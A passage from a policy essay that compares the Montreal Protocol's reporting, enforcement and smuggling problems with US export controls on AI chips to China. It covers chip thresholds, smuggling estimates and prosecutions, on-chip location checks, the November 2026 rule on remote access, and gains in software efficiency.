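By contrast, progress in hardware makes fixed thresholds more restrictive. The B200 scores more than seven times as high as the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. As chips improve, the best one a Chinese company can buy freely falls further behind the best one available, and more ordinary products need licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips not made for data centres in 2023, partly because it expected this, but the RTX 4090 was already too fast to qualify.

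TPP also measures only what a chip could do under ideal conditions. In practice, how much work a developer gets from a chip also depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76% of the TPP of an H100, but a developer may not get 76% as much work from it.

TPP is practical for customs officers and exporters, though, because anyone with a datasheet can calculate it and a laboratory can check it. A measure of how well a chip runs real AI models would be closer to what governments care about, but the results would depend on which models the testers chose and how well their engineers had prepared the software, and companies would dispute them. The bureau chose a cruder measure that people can apply consistently, which is reasonable as long as it keeps revising the thresholds.

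### The case for limiting totals

A Chinese company would need about 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100, and the 2023 thresholds would not limit how many it could buy. Limits on individual chips therefore restrict the quality of a buyer's chips but not its total computing power.

The thresholds do make that computing power more expensive. At their maximum ratings, 6.7 H20s use nearly four times as much electricity as one H100 and need almost seven times as much silicon. This helps a policy of denial, because the buyer has to spend more on factories, power and networks to get the same result. But the thresholds alone will not stop a company that can afford the extra cost.

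The United States once planned to limit totals. Its January 2025 scheme for licensing chips worldwide gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Smaller buyers could use an exemption with its own annual maximum. Sellers using the exemption had to notify the government before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. This was the closest American rules have come to the Protocol's limits on national totals, but the allocations did not apply to the United States or its closest allies. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme.

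The remaining limit is the 50% cap in the January 2026 conditions, which is relative to American sales. The bureau counts it in total processing performance (TPP) and applies it to each chip model separately, so sales of one model do not reduce how much of another can be sold.

An overall limit would remove most of the incentive to design chips like the H20. Each H20 would use up 2,368 points of the buyer's allowance, and scoring just below 2,400 instead of just above it would make no difference. Buyers could choose their own mix of chips, as countries could choose which CFCs to cut. Officials would no longer have to guess which future products might fall between two thresholds.

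But the usefulness of a total depends on the weights used to calculate it. The 6.7 H20s that equal one H100 in TPP together have eight times its memory bandwidth. If an allowance counted only TPP, companies that mainly wanted to run models would buy chips with weak processors and fast memory, and they could serve far more users than the total would suggest. The Protocol largely avoids this problem because ODP measures ozone depletion, the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

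Governments could partly address this problem by following the treaty, which puts CFCs and halons in separate groups. They could set one limit for total TPP and another for total memory bandwidth, so that buyers could not make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. They would also have to lower both limits regularly as software improves, even if nobody bought another chip.

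## Can anyone tell where the chemicals and the chips end up?

A limit or a licensing rule works only if someone finds out when a company breaks it. Countries in the Montreal Protocol report how much of the controlled chemicals they make and trade, and scientists can check the world total by sampling the air. Officials enforcing the chip controls rely on company records, tips and occasional inspections, and have no independent way to measure how many restricted chips are in China.

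### How countries account for the chemicals

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol requires every member to tell the Ozone Secretariat each year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported, exported, used as feedstock and destroyed. Members have nine months from the end of the year to send the figures.

Reporting started badly. By the end of October 1998, only 88 of the 168 countries that owed figures for 1997 had sent them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. DeSombre writes that the members had already decided in 1994 that a developing country could lose its later deadlines and other special treatment if it kept withholding its baseline figures. Reporting is now almost complete. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) records figures from every country for every year from 1986 to 2023, and only Armenia's were missing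 for 2024.

Much of the trade appears in two countries' reports, so the reports can be checked against each other. If one country reports selling 500 tonnes to another, and the buyer reports only 300, either someone has made a mistake or 200 tonnes went somewhere else. Exporters named the destination for 99% of what they shipped in 2024, by weight, and the secretariat sent the totals to the 161 importing countries for comparison. Importers named the source for only 72%, because that part of the form is voluntary.

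Since 2000, members have also had to license imports and exports. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4B* extends this to used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals, so a trader can't get around the licence requirement by calling a shipment recycled. By 2008, 159 countries had set up the licensing systems that the treaty's 1997 amendment required, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/14*.

If a country seems to have broken its limits, the members follow a procedure that they last revised substantially in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998):

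1. Another member, the secretariat or the country itself raises the problem. A member that complains about another has to supply evidence, and the secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks.
2. An Implementation Committee of ten countries, drawn from different regions, examines the explanation and usually works out a plan for the country to get back within its limits.
3. The full meeting of the parties decides what to do. It can offer money or technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including trade.

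Most cases are small, and many are clerical errors. Eight possible breaches for 2024 were still open when the committee finished its work in 2025, and five were resolved once the countries corrected their figures. Mozambique, for example, first reported using 81% more HFCs than its limit, then revised the figure to just below the limit. Mali's figure for 2025 is nearly four times its limit, and the secretariat is waiting for an explanation.

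The committee works mainly from figures that governments supply, so it is good at finding mistakes and identifying countries that need help. It is unlikely to find a factory that a government doesn't know about or chooses not to report.

### The black market in CFCs

The treaty's first large enforcement problem was smuggling into rich countries. In the mid-1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among goods smuggled through some American ports. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. Legal sellers were losing business to smugglers, so they had some reason to estimate high. But even a 10% cheating rate could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling, Jerry Mahlman of NOAA warned.

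DeSombre blames the smuggling mostly on demand. About 90% of American cars had air conditioning, and converting an older car to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800. Many owners preferred to refill the old system. Legal CFCs were at least ten times as expensive as smuggled ones, largely because of the American tax, which by 1995 added about $160 to a 30-pound canister of CFC-12. A garage that bought smuggled CFCs could charge its customers less and still make up to $2,000 per canister.

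Supply was plentiful because developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and factories in rich countries could make some for export. Russia had missed its deadline, and many of the smuggled chemicals seem to have come from there. Recycled CFCs were legal and looked the same as new ones, so a smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled. A smuggler could also declare that a shipment was only passing through the United States, then never send it on.

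So the tax and the later deadlines that helped the treaty work also contributed to the smuggling. DeSombre argued that the faster phase-out helped the ozone layer far more than the smuggling harmed it, and expected the black market to shrink as old cars left the road.

Chip smuggling is less likely to fade in the same way. Large industrial users avoided smuggled CFCs partly because the chemicals were often impure and could damage expensive equipment. A smuggled Nvidia chip comes off the same production line as a legal one and works just as well, although its buyer can't count on the manufacturer for repairs. Demand for CFCs was also bound to fall as substitutes spread, whereas Chinese companies want more computing power every year.

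The sellers' interests differ too. Legal CFC dealers reported smugglers to an American government tip line because they were losing customers to them. Nvidia loses much less from a smuggled chip than those dealers lost from a smuggled canister, because it has usually been paid for the chip already. Still, the company told Tom's Hardware that diversion is "a losing proposition across the board", and it does not support smuggled products.

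### How scientists found illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. Scientists still measured the gas in air samples from remote places such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii and the South Pole, where the air has had time to mix.

Scientists can calculate emissions from those air samples because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 106,000 tonnes should disappear in a year. If the samples show a fall of only 50,000 tonnes, about 56,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air. Some leakage from old equipment is normal, but it should shrink as the equipment wears out.

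In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, after 2012. Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 into the stratosphere could explain part of what they saw, so they used atmospheric models to separate this effect from emissions. They also found that the difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown, which suggested a northern source. At Mauna Loa, high readings of CFC-11 tended to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

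Investigators soon found a likely use for the gas. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used monitoring stations on Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island. These stations are close enough to China to record pollution spikes before the wind dilutes them. The team used weather models to trace each spike upwind. They estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because few stations were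 close enough to other industrial regions to detect it.

China's government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in one year, to roughly their level before the rise.

No government could have hidden this by falsifying its reports, because scientists in several countries were sampling air that had already crossed the border. But detection took more than five years and depended on having stations in the right places. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

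Detection was also useful because China belonged to the treaty. It had agreed not to produce CFC-11, other members could question it about the evidence, and its police could enter the factories. If American analysts found a data centre full of smuggled chips near Shanghai, the Chinese government would have no treaty obligation to close it.

### How many chips reach China?

No public register lists who owns each AI chip. Nvidia knows the serial numbers of the chips it ships, but it often sells them to server makers, who sell the servers to dealers or data-centre operators, who may resell them. A working chip gives off heat like any other electronics and releases nothing that could identify it from a distance. Analysts therefore have to estimate the number of smuggled chips from incomplete evidence.

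Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced one of the more careful estimates of chip smuggling to China for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in June 2025. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied largely on reported deals and sellers, and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported. The range reflects that uncertainty, but it is too wide to show whether few or many chips were getting past the controls.

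The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export rules in spring 2025. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade.

The largest claim comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. If each chip, with its share of the server, uses between 1.4 and 1.8 kilowatts, that would be roughly 830,000 to 1.1 million chips.

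Part of the article's evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap is innocent, as the article acknowledges, because Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

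That difference also makes the figures useful, because they show goods arriving by an indirect route. An importer who has broken American law may not have broken Chinese law, and so may declare the goods openly. The category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues use prices to tell them apart from AI servers. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, which is far too much for ordinary servers but about right for AI servers.

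This is good evidence that expensive AI servers are reaching China through Southeast Asia, but it supports only part of the claimed total of 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, which would hold about 220,000 chips at eight per server. Those chips would use 300 to 400 megawatts, or about a quarter of the claimed total at most. The 1.5-gigawatt figure may cover several years, and Nanos and colleagues think the biggest source is re-exports from the United States, but they share the details only with paying customers. SemiAnalysis sells these data, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a striking number, but also a reason to be accurate, since investors pay for the figures.

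Trade statistics also can't distinguish smuggled servers from any that entered under a licence. The claim is worth taking seriously, but outsiders can't yet check most of it.

### What the prosecutions show

Criminal cases give firmer evidence about individual schemes. Quartz (2026) lists several. One, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved alleged exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty, and prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. In another, prosecutors in Florida accused four people of using a company registered as an estate agency to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand.

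The largest case began in March 2026. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its co-founders. Prosecutors allege that they sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The men allegedly had dummy servers set up in a warehouse to make inspectors think the real ones were still there.

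The $160 million and $510 million together would buy about 13,000 chips, at $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, which is less than a tenth of the median estimate for 2024 alone. The estimate may be too high, but prosecutors also find only some of the smuggling, and cases take years to investigate.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to judge a large customer. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. At $50,000 each, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips.

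An investigator would have to find out whether the chips left Southeast Asia or whether Chinese customers only used them over a network, which was generally lawful until November 2026. Sales records alone can't show which happened, so someone has to go to the data centres and check that the chips are there.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks later wrote to the Commerce Department that press reports available at the time contradicted such statements, and asked whether the remarks had influenced officials who granted Nvidia's export licences. Huang acknowledged smuggling when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I do believe that computers are being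 smuggled with our chips in it".

The written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is more guarded. Huang said he believed Nvidia had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. This could be true even if many customers were smuggling, as long as Nvidia's staff did not suspect them. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

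Both parties on the Senate Banking Committee blamed the government as well as Nvidia. Warren asked in her opening statement why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

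### Inspections

BIS can send officers to check that a chip is where its buyer promised to keep it, but it has very few officers abroad. Grunewald and Fist noted that in 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes Singapore and Malaysia. That officer was responsible for every kind of controlled good.

Random sampling could make a small staff more effective, because inspectors wouldn't need to count every chip. Suppose a buyer acquired 10,000 chips and secretly sold 5% of them. An inspector who asks to see 59 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But the inspector needs a complete list of serial numbers, and BIS has no general register that would supply one.

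The inspector also has to make sure that each chip is real, because dummy servers can fool someone who walks through a warehouse counting boxes. The inspector could detect them by switching on each chip and having it sign a message with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it.

Surprise also matters, because a company with a month's notice of an inspection could borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections rather than random or short-notice ones like those used for nuclear sites. Rehman is not a lawyer and doesn't claim to have studied the bill deeply, but the criticism is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by requiring unannounced visits when it writes the detailed rules.

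### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help to prove where it is. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so light would need at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's key.

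Location checks need trusted servers close to where companies claim to keep their chips. The chips must also be online, and some secure data centres block outside connections. A chip that stops replying could be in China, but it could also be broken or in storage. Officials would still have to investigate, but they would know where to start. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, so one that a Chinese company rents in Singapore would pass.

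Nvidia described optional location-checking software in late 2025, and Huang told the Senate that the company had since deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Smugglers are unlikely to volunteer for such checks, so an optional system is mostly useful to honest buyers who want to prove that they have not diverted their chips.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose location signals but could also settle for inspections or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements from the companies. If Commerce accepted statements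 alone, the act would add little to what exporters already collect.

The chip industry questions whether the stronger option would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about it. Foster has an interest in the bill passing, but Nvidia's own software also suggests that at least a basic version of tracking is practical.

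The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected that month. If it passed at the end of the year, chips could leave the United States without location checks until the end of 2027. Chips sold before then might never have the checks, unless Nvidia could add them through a software update. But computing capacity is growing so fast that older chips would soon matter less.

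### What could do the job of air sampling?

Location checks on chips depend on Nvidia, its customers and the security of a key, whereas air sampling for CFC-11 needed no cooperation from the factories that made it. One of the open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is how governments could monitor computing power. Three kinds of outside evidence are available now, but none can identify a chip the way an air sample can identify CFC-11.

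Electricity use is the hardest thing to hide at a large site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, and analysts may be able to find its power lines and substation. But China's electricity system supplies nearly 1,200 gigawatts on average, so even smuggled chips drawing 1.5 gigawatts would use only about 0.13% of it. 1,000 chips need about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can draw without attracting attention.

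Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power it will use. The images can't show whether the servers inside contain Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. But an analyst with an independent estimate of Huawei's chip production could compare it with the data centres' capacity, and large data centres that Chinese chips couldn't fill would be suspicious.

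Analysts can also apply the scientists' method to the supply chain, by subtracting the chips they can locate from the chips that factories have shipped. Nanos and colleagues do this too, and find that far more chips leave the factories than appear in data centres outside China. But a small error in either total causes a large error in the difference. If factories ship 5 million chips and analysts locate 4.5 million, give or take 10%, the number missing could be anywhere from 50,000 to 950,000. Some of the missing chips would be in warehouses or in data centres whose owners prefer not to publicise them.

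Customs records could narrow that range, since they show which goods crossed which borders. But the most revealing records come from China's customs service, which could stop publishing them or group AI servers with other electronics in the data. Smugglers could also declare the servers as something else.

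## Can restricted buyers rent chips abroad or rely on older ones?

An AI chip can be used remotely, whereas a refrigerant has to be inside the refrigerator it cools. A company in Shanghai can send its program and training data to a data centre in Malaysia, run the program there and download the trained model. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters of one byte each, takes about an hour and a half to download at one gigabit a second. The chips never enter China, and the United States no longer has an export control specifically for trained models.

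The Montreal Protocol had much less trouble with work moving abroad, because it limited every member. If a German company moved its refrigerator factory to Malaysia, the CFCs it used there counted towards Malaysia's consumption, although Malaysia's limits took effect later. The chip controls set no limit for Malaysia, so until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally do there what it could not do at home.

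### Why renting was legal

Export law traditionally applied to sending things abroad. With cloud computing, the customer received the results of a calculation, but the machine stayed where it was. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

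As a result, the rules restricted owning chips much more than renting them. From November 2023 a seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary without a licence. BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but most commercial work was unaffected.

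Several reported rentals were large. The *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives holding training data, because sending that much data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, which would hold about 2,400 chips at eight per server.

The newspaper reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the chips for about $100 million. In March 2026, the newspaper reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Those chips would equal about 82,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP).

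Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips, also had a rental business. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the company used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

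The rule of 19 November 2026 has two parts. It requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and a new section 744.24 of the export regulations controls data centres with Chinese customers anywhere in the world. Section 744.24 depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is, so a data centre in Norway could need a licence. Press accounts have sometimes confused the two parts. A TechSpot subheading limits the block on remote access to five countries, though the article itself gets this right, and Johnson describes the restricted data centres as being in countries under American arms embargoes.

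The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires this licence only if the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such a customer, directly or indirectly. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from deliberate ignorance. A server maker that avoids asking about an operator's tenants could therefore still break the rule. An honest supplier several sales away from the tenant may know little about it, so the rule also requires thorough checks on customers and their owners.

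The threshold for "significant" computing power, about 760 H100s, applies to the combined total across linked sites, which gives operators a reason to reorganise their sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also covers cases where an operator takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. This counts as a transfer even if the chips never move, so the owner or operator has to apply, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

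Companies also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign equipment. American export law normally exempts many foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of their value, or 10% for a few destinations. Under the 25% limit, a foreign-built system worth $1 million with $200,000 of American chips could be exempt. But Morrison Foerster explains that sellers cannot use this exemption if they know the chips will go to a data centre covered by section 744.24.

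Officials can approve licences under the rule, and they review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Operators don't need a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. BIS says these do not pose the same security threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer is running.

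### Services that already existed

Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording may reflect the legal difficulty of showing that anyone has exported or transferred anything when neither the chips nor the customer has changed. Threatening to refuse the operator more chips is simpler, and the threat is strong because data centres need new chips to stay competitive.

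The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier deployments were legal. The dispute probably depends on what "for" means in guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in May 2026. The guidance says that a licence was already necessary for chips that are "for" companies with Chinese headquarters, even outside China. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 chips to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant. A prosecutor could argue that the chips were for the tenant, so the seller had needed a licence since 2023. The seller could cite the bureau's own opinions that cloud computing was not an export. If the prosecutor's reading prevailed, many deals that lawyers had approved would have been illegal.

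The May guidance let genuine data-centre operators carry on for the time being. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that this applied even to operators that might have received chips without a valid licence. The 90-day deadline removes much of that reassurance for operators with large Chinese tenants.

### Data centres in the United States, and small customers

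Section 744.24 does not stop Chinese companies from using chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers in a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia. *The Information* reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

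Customers can also stay below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A company renting 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could do the same amount of computing in about five months. V3 is now an old model, but many useful or dangerous systems need no more computing power than it did.

A company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,570. Each group could run finished models without any connection to the others. Training one model across all ten would be harder because the chips have to share results, but researchers have reduced how often they need to. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips. The method performed as well as ordinary training, though the groups exchanged data 500 times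 less often. Showing that this works for the largest models is harder. Unrelated operators might also count as linked if a customer joined their sites closely enough. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or the way it adds up sites.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control a foreign person's access to a restricted chip over a network much as it controls exports. This could extend to chips in US data centres, although BIS would first have to write the rules. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was not yet law in early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

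There is a case for leaving some rentals legal. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can keep records of large customers, check their activity and cut them off. Nobody can do that with a chip in a Chinese company's own building. A Chinese developer renting a chip in Virginia gets the same computing power as it would from owning one, but the American government can end the rental. That helps only if someone is monitoring the customer and is willing to act before the customer downloads the model.

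Remote access is also a concern when chips are sold to China. The January 2026 conditions for these sales require buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users, and the Federal Register notice requires applicants to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Otherwise, a Chinese cloud company could get a licence for civilian work and rent the chips to the military.

### The first effects

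The rule seems to have disrupted business quickly. Nanos and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule covers. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

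These reports come from the first weeks of the rule and don't separate the effects of its two parts. The new country licences alone would delay many deliveries, whoever the tenants were. Shipments may partly recover once officials start deciding applications.

Other companies will probably take over much of the capacity that Chinese tenants lose. American companies can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company could therefore buy servers from a Malaysian operator that has lost its Chinese customer.

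### Chips bought before the rules

Export controls stop new sales but don't remove chips buyers already have. High-Flyer, the investment company behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the cluster equals about 3,150 H100s.

Buyers also stock up when they expect tighter rules. In August 2023, two months before the United States restricted the A800, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of that was for roughly 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year.

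Chinese buyers also added computing power with chips designed to fall below the limits, such as Nvidia's H20. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that Nvidia would sell China more than a million H20s that year. A million H20s have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 150,000 H100s, but the H20's fast memory makes it much more useful for running models than for training them.

### Joining weaker chips together

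A company can make up for slow chips by using more of them. Running a finished model this way is fairly easy, because each server can run its own copy for different users. Training is harder, because the chips have to keep sharing results and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

Meta reported that unexpected faults interrupted its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Matching those chips' total processing performance (TPP) with older A100s would take about 52,000 of them. If each A100 caused as many faults as an H100, the run would stop about once an hour. The A100s would also use about 1.8 times as much electricity and need a much larger network.

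The job is still possible. Developers save their progress often, so they may lose only minutes of work to a fault, and China has plenty of electricity. But the company needs more engineers and buildings to get the same result, and some of its chips will be idle while others catch up.

### Getting more from each chip

Better software can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and DeepSeek was the best-known example in early 2025. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so each token takes much less arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, about eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. V3 matched or beat that Llama model on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

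The comparison understates the computing power DeepSeek used. The 2.788 million chip-hours exclude earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek described a way to process long documents with less computation, by having the model consult only selected earlier tokens. But the company acknowledged that V3.2 still had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had used less computing power in training.

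Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer with an eighth of a rival's computing power could match the rival's present model in two years. But the rival can apply the same improvements to its larger supply of chips, so it will have a better model by then.

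Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency lets more developers reach any given capability, while those with the most computing power still reach new ones first. Greater efficiency therefore weakens a policy of keeping a dangerous capability from everyone else more than it weakens a policy of staying ahead.

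Later research suggests that developers with few chips gain less from better software than the average implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues repeated experiments with many of the main improvements since 2012. Most of the estimated gain came from changes that help more as models get larger, especially the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Small models had improved much more slowly. If that pattern continues, a company can't fully replace missing chips with better software, because some of the best improvements need many chips to deliver their full benefit.

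### Old refrigerators and old chips

The Montreal Protocol left a similar gap. It limited the production and trade of CFCs but did not require countries to collect those already in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Scientists call these leaking stores "banks". In *Quantifying Contributions of Chlorofluorocarbon Banks to Emissions* (2020), Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated that the remaining banks could delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by about six years unless they were collected and destroyed.

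The banks of CFCs in old foam and refrigerators do at least shrink, because almost no one is making more and each kilogram can leak only once. If foam loses 3% of its remaining CFCs each year, half will be gone in about 23 years. The owners of old refrigerators also have nothing to gain by pooling their CFCs.

After rich countries stopped producing halons in 1994, fire-safety companies pooled existing stocks. They collected halons from buildings that could manage without them and supplied them to aircraft and other users that still needed them. The Montreal Protocol allowed this because reusing old halons avoided the need for new ones. The stocks still shrink whenever someone uses halons to put out a fire.

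A chip can run for years before it fails, and its owner can move it from an office to a large cluster where it is more useful. Better software also makes it more productive over time. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, an A100 could do 64 times as much useful work in October 2026 as in October 2022, though Gundlach's results suggest a smaller gain for small models. China's old A100s can do far more than when it bought them, but they make up a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power, which grew more than a hundredfold over the same four years.

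## Is there a harmless substitute for advanced chips?

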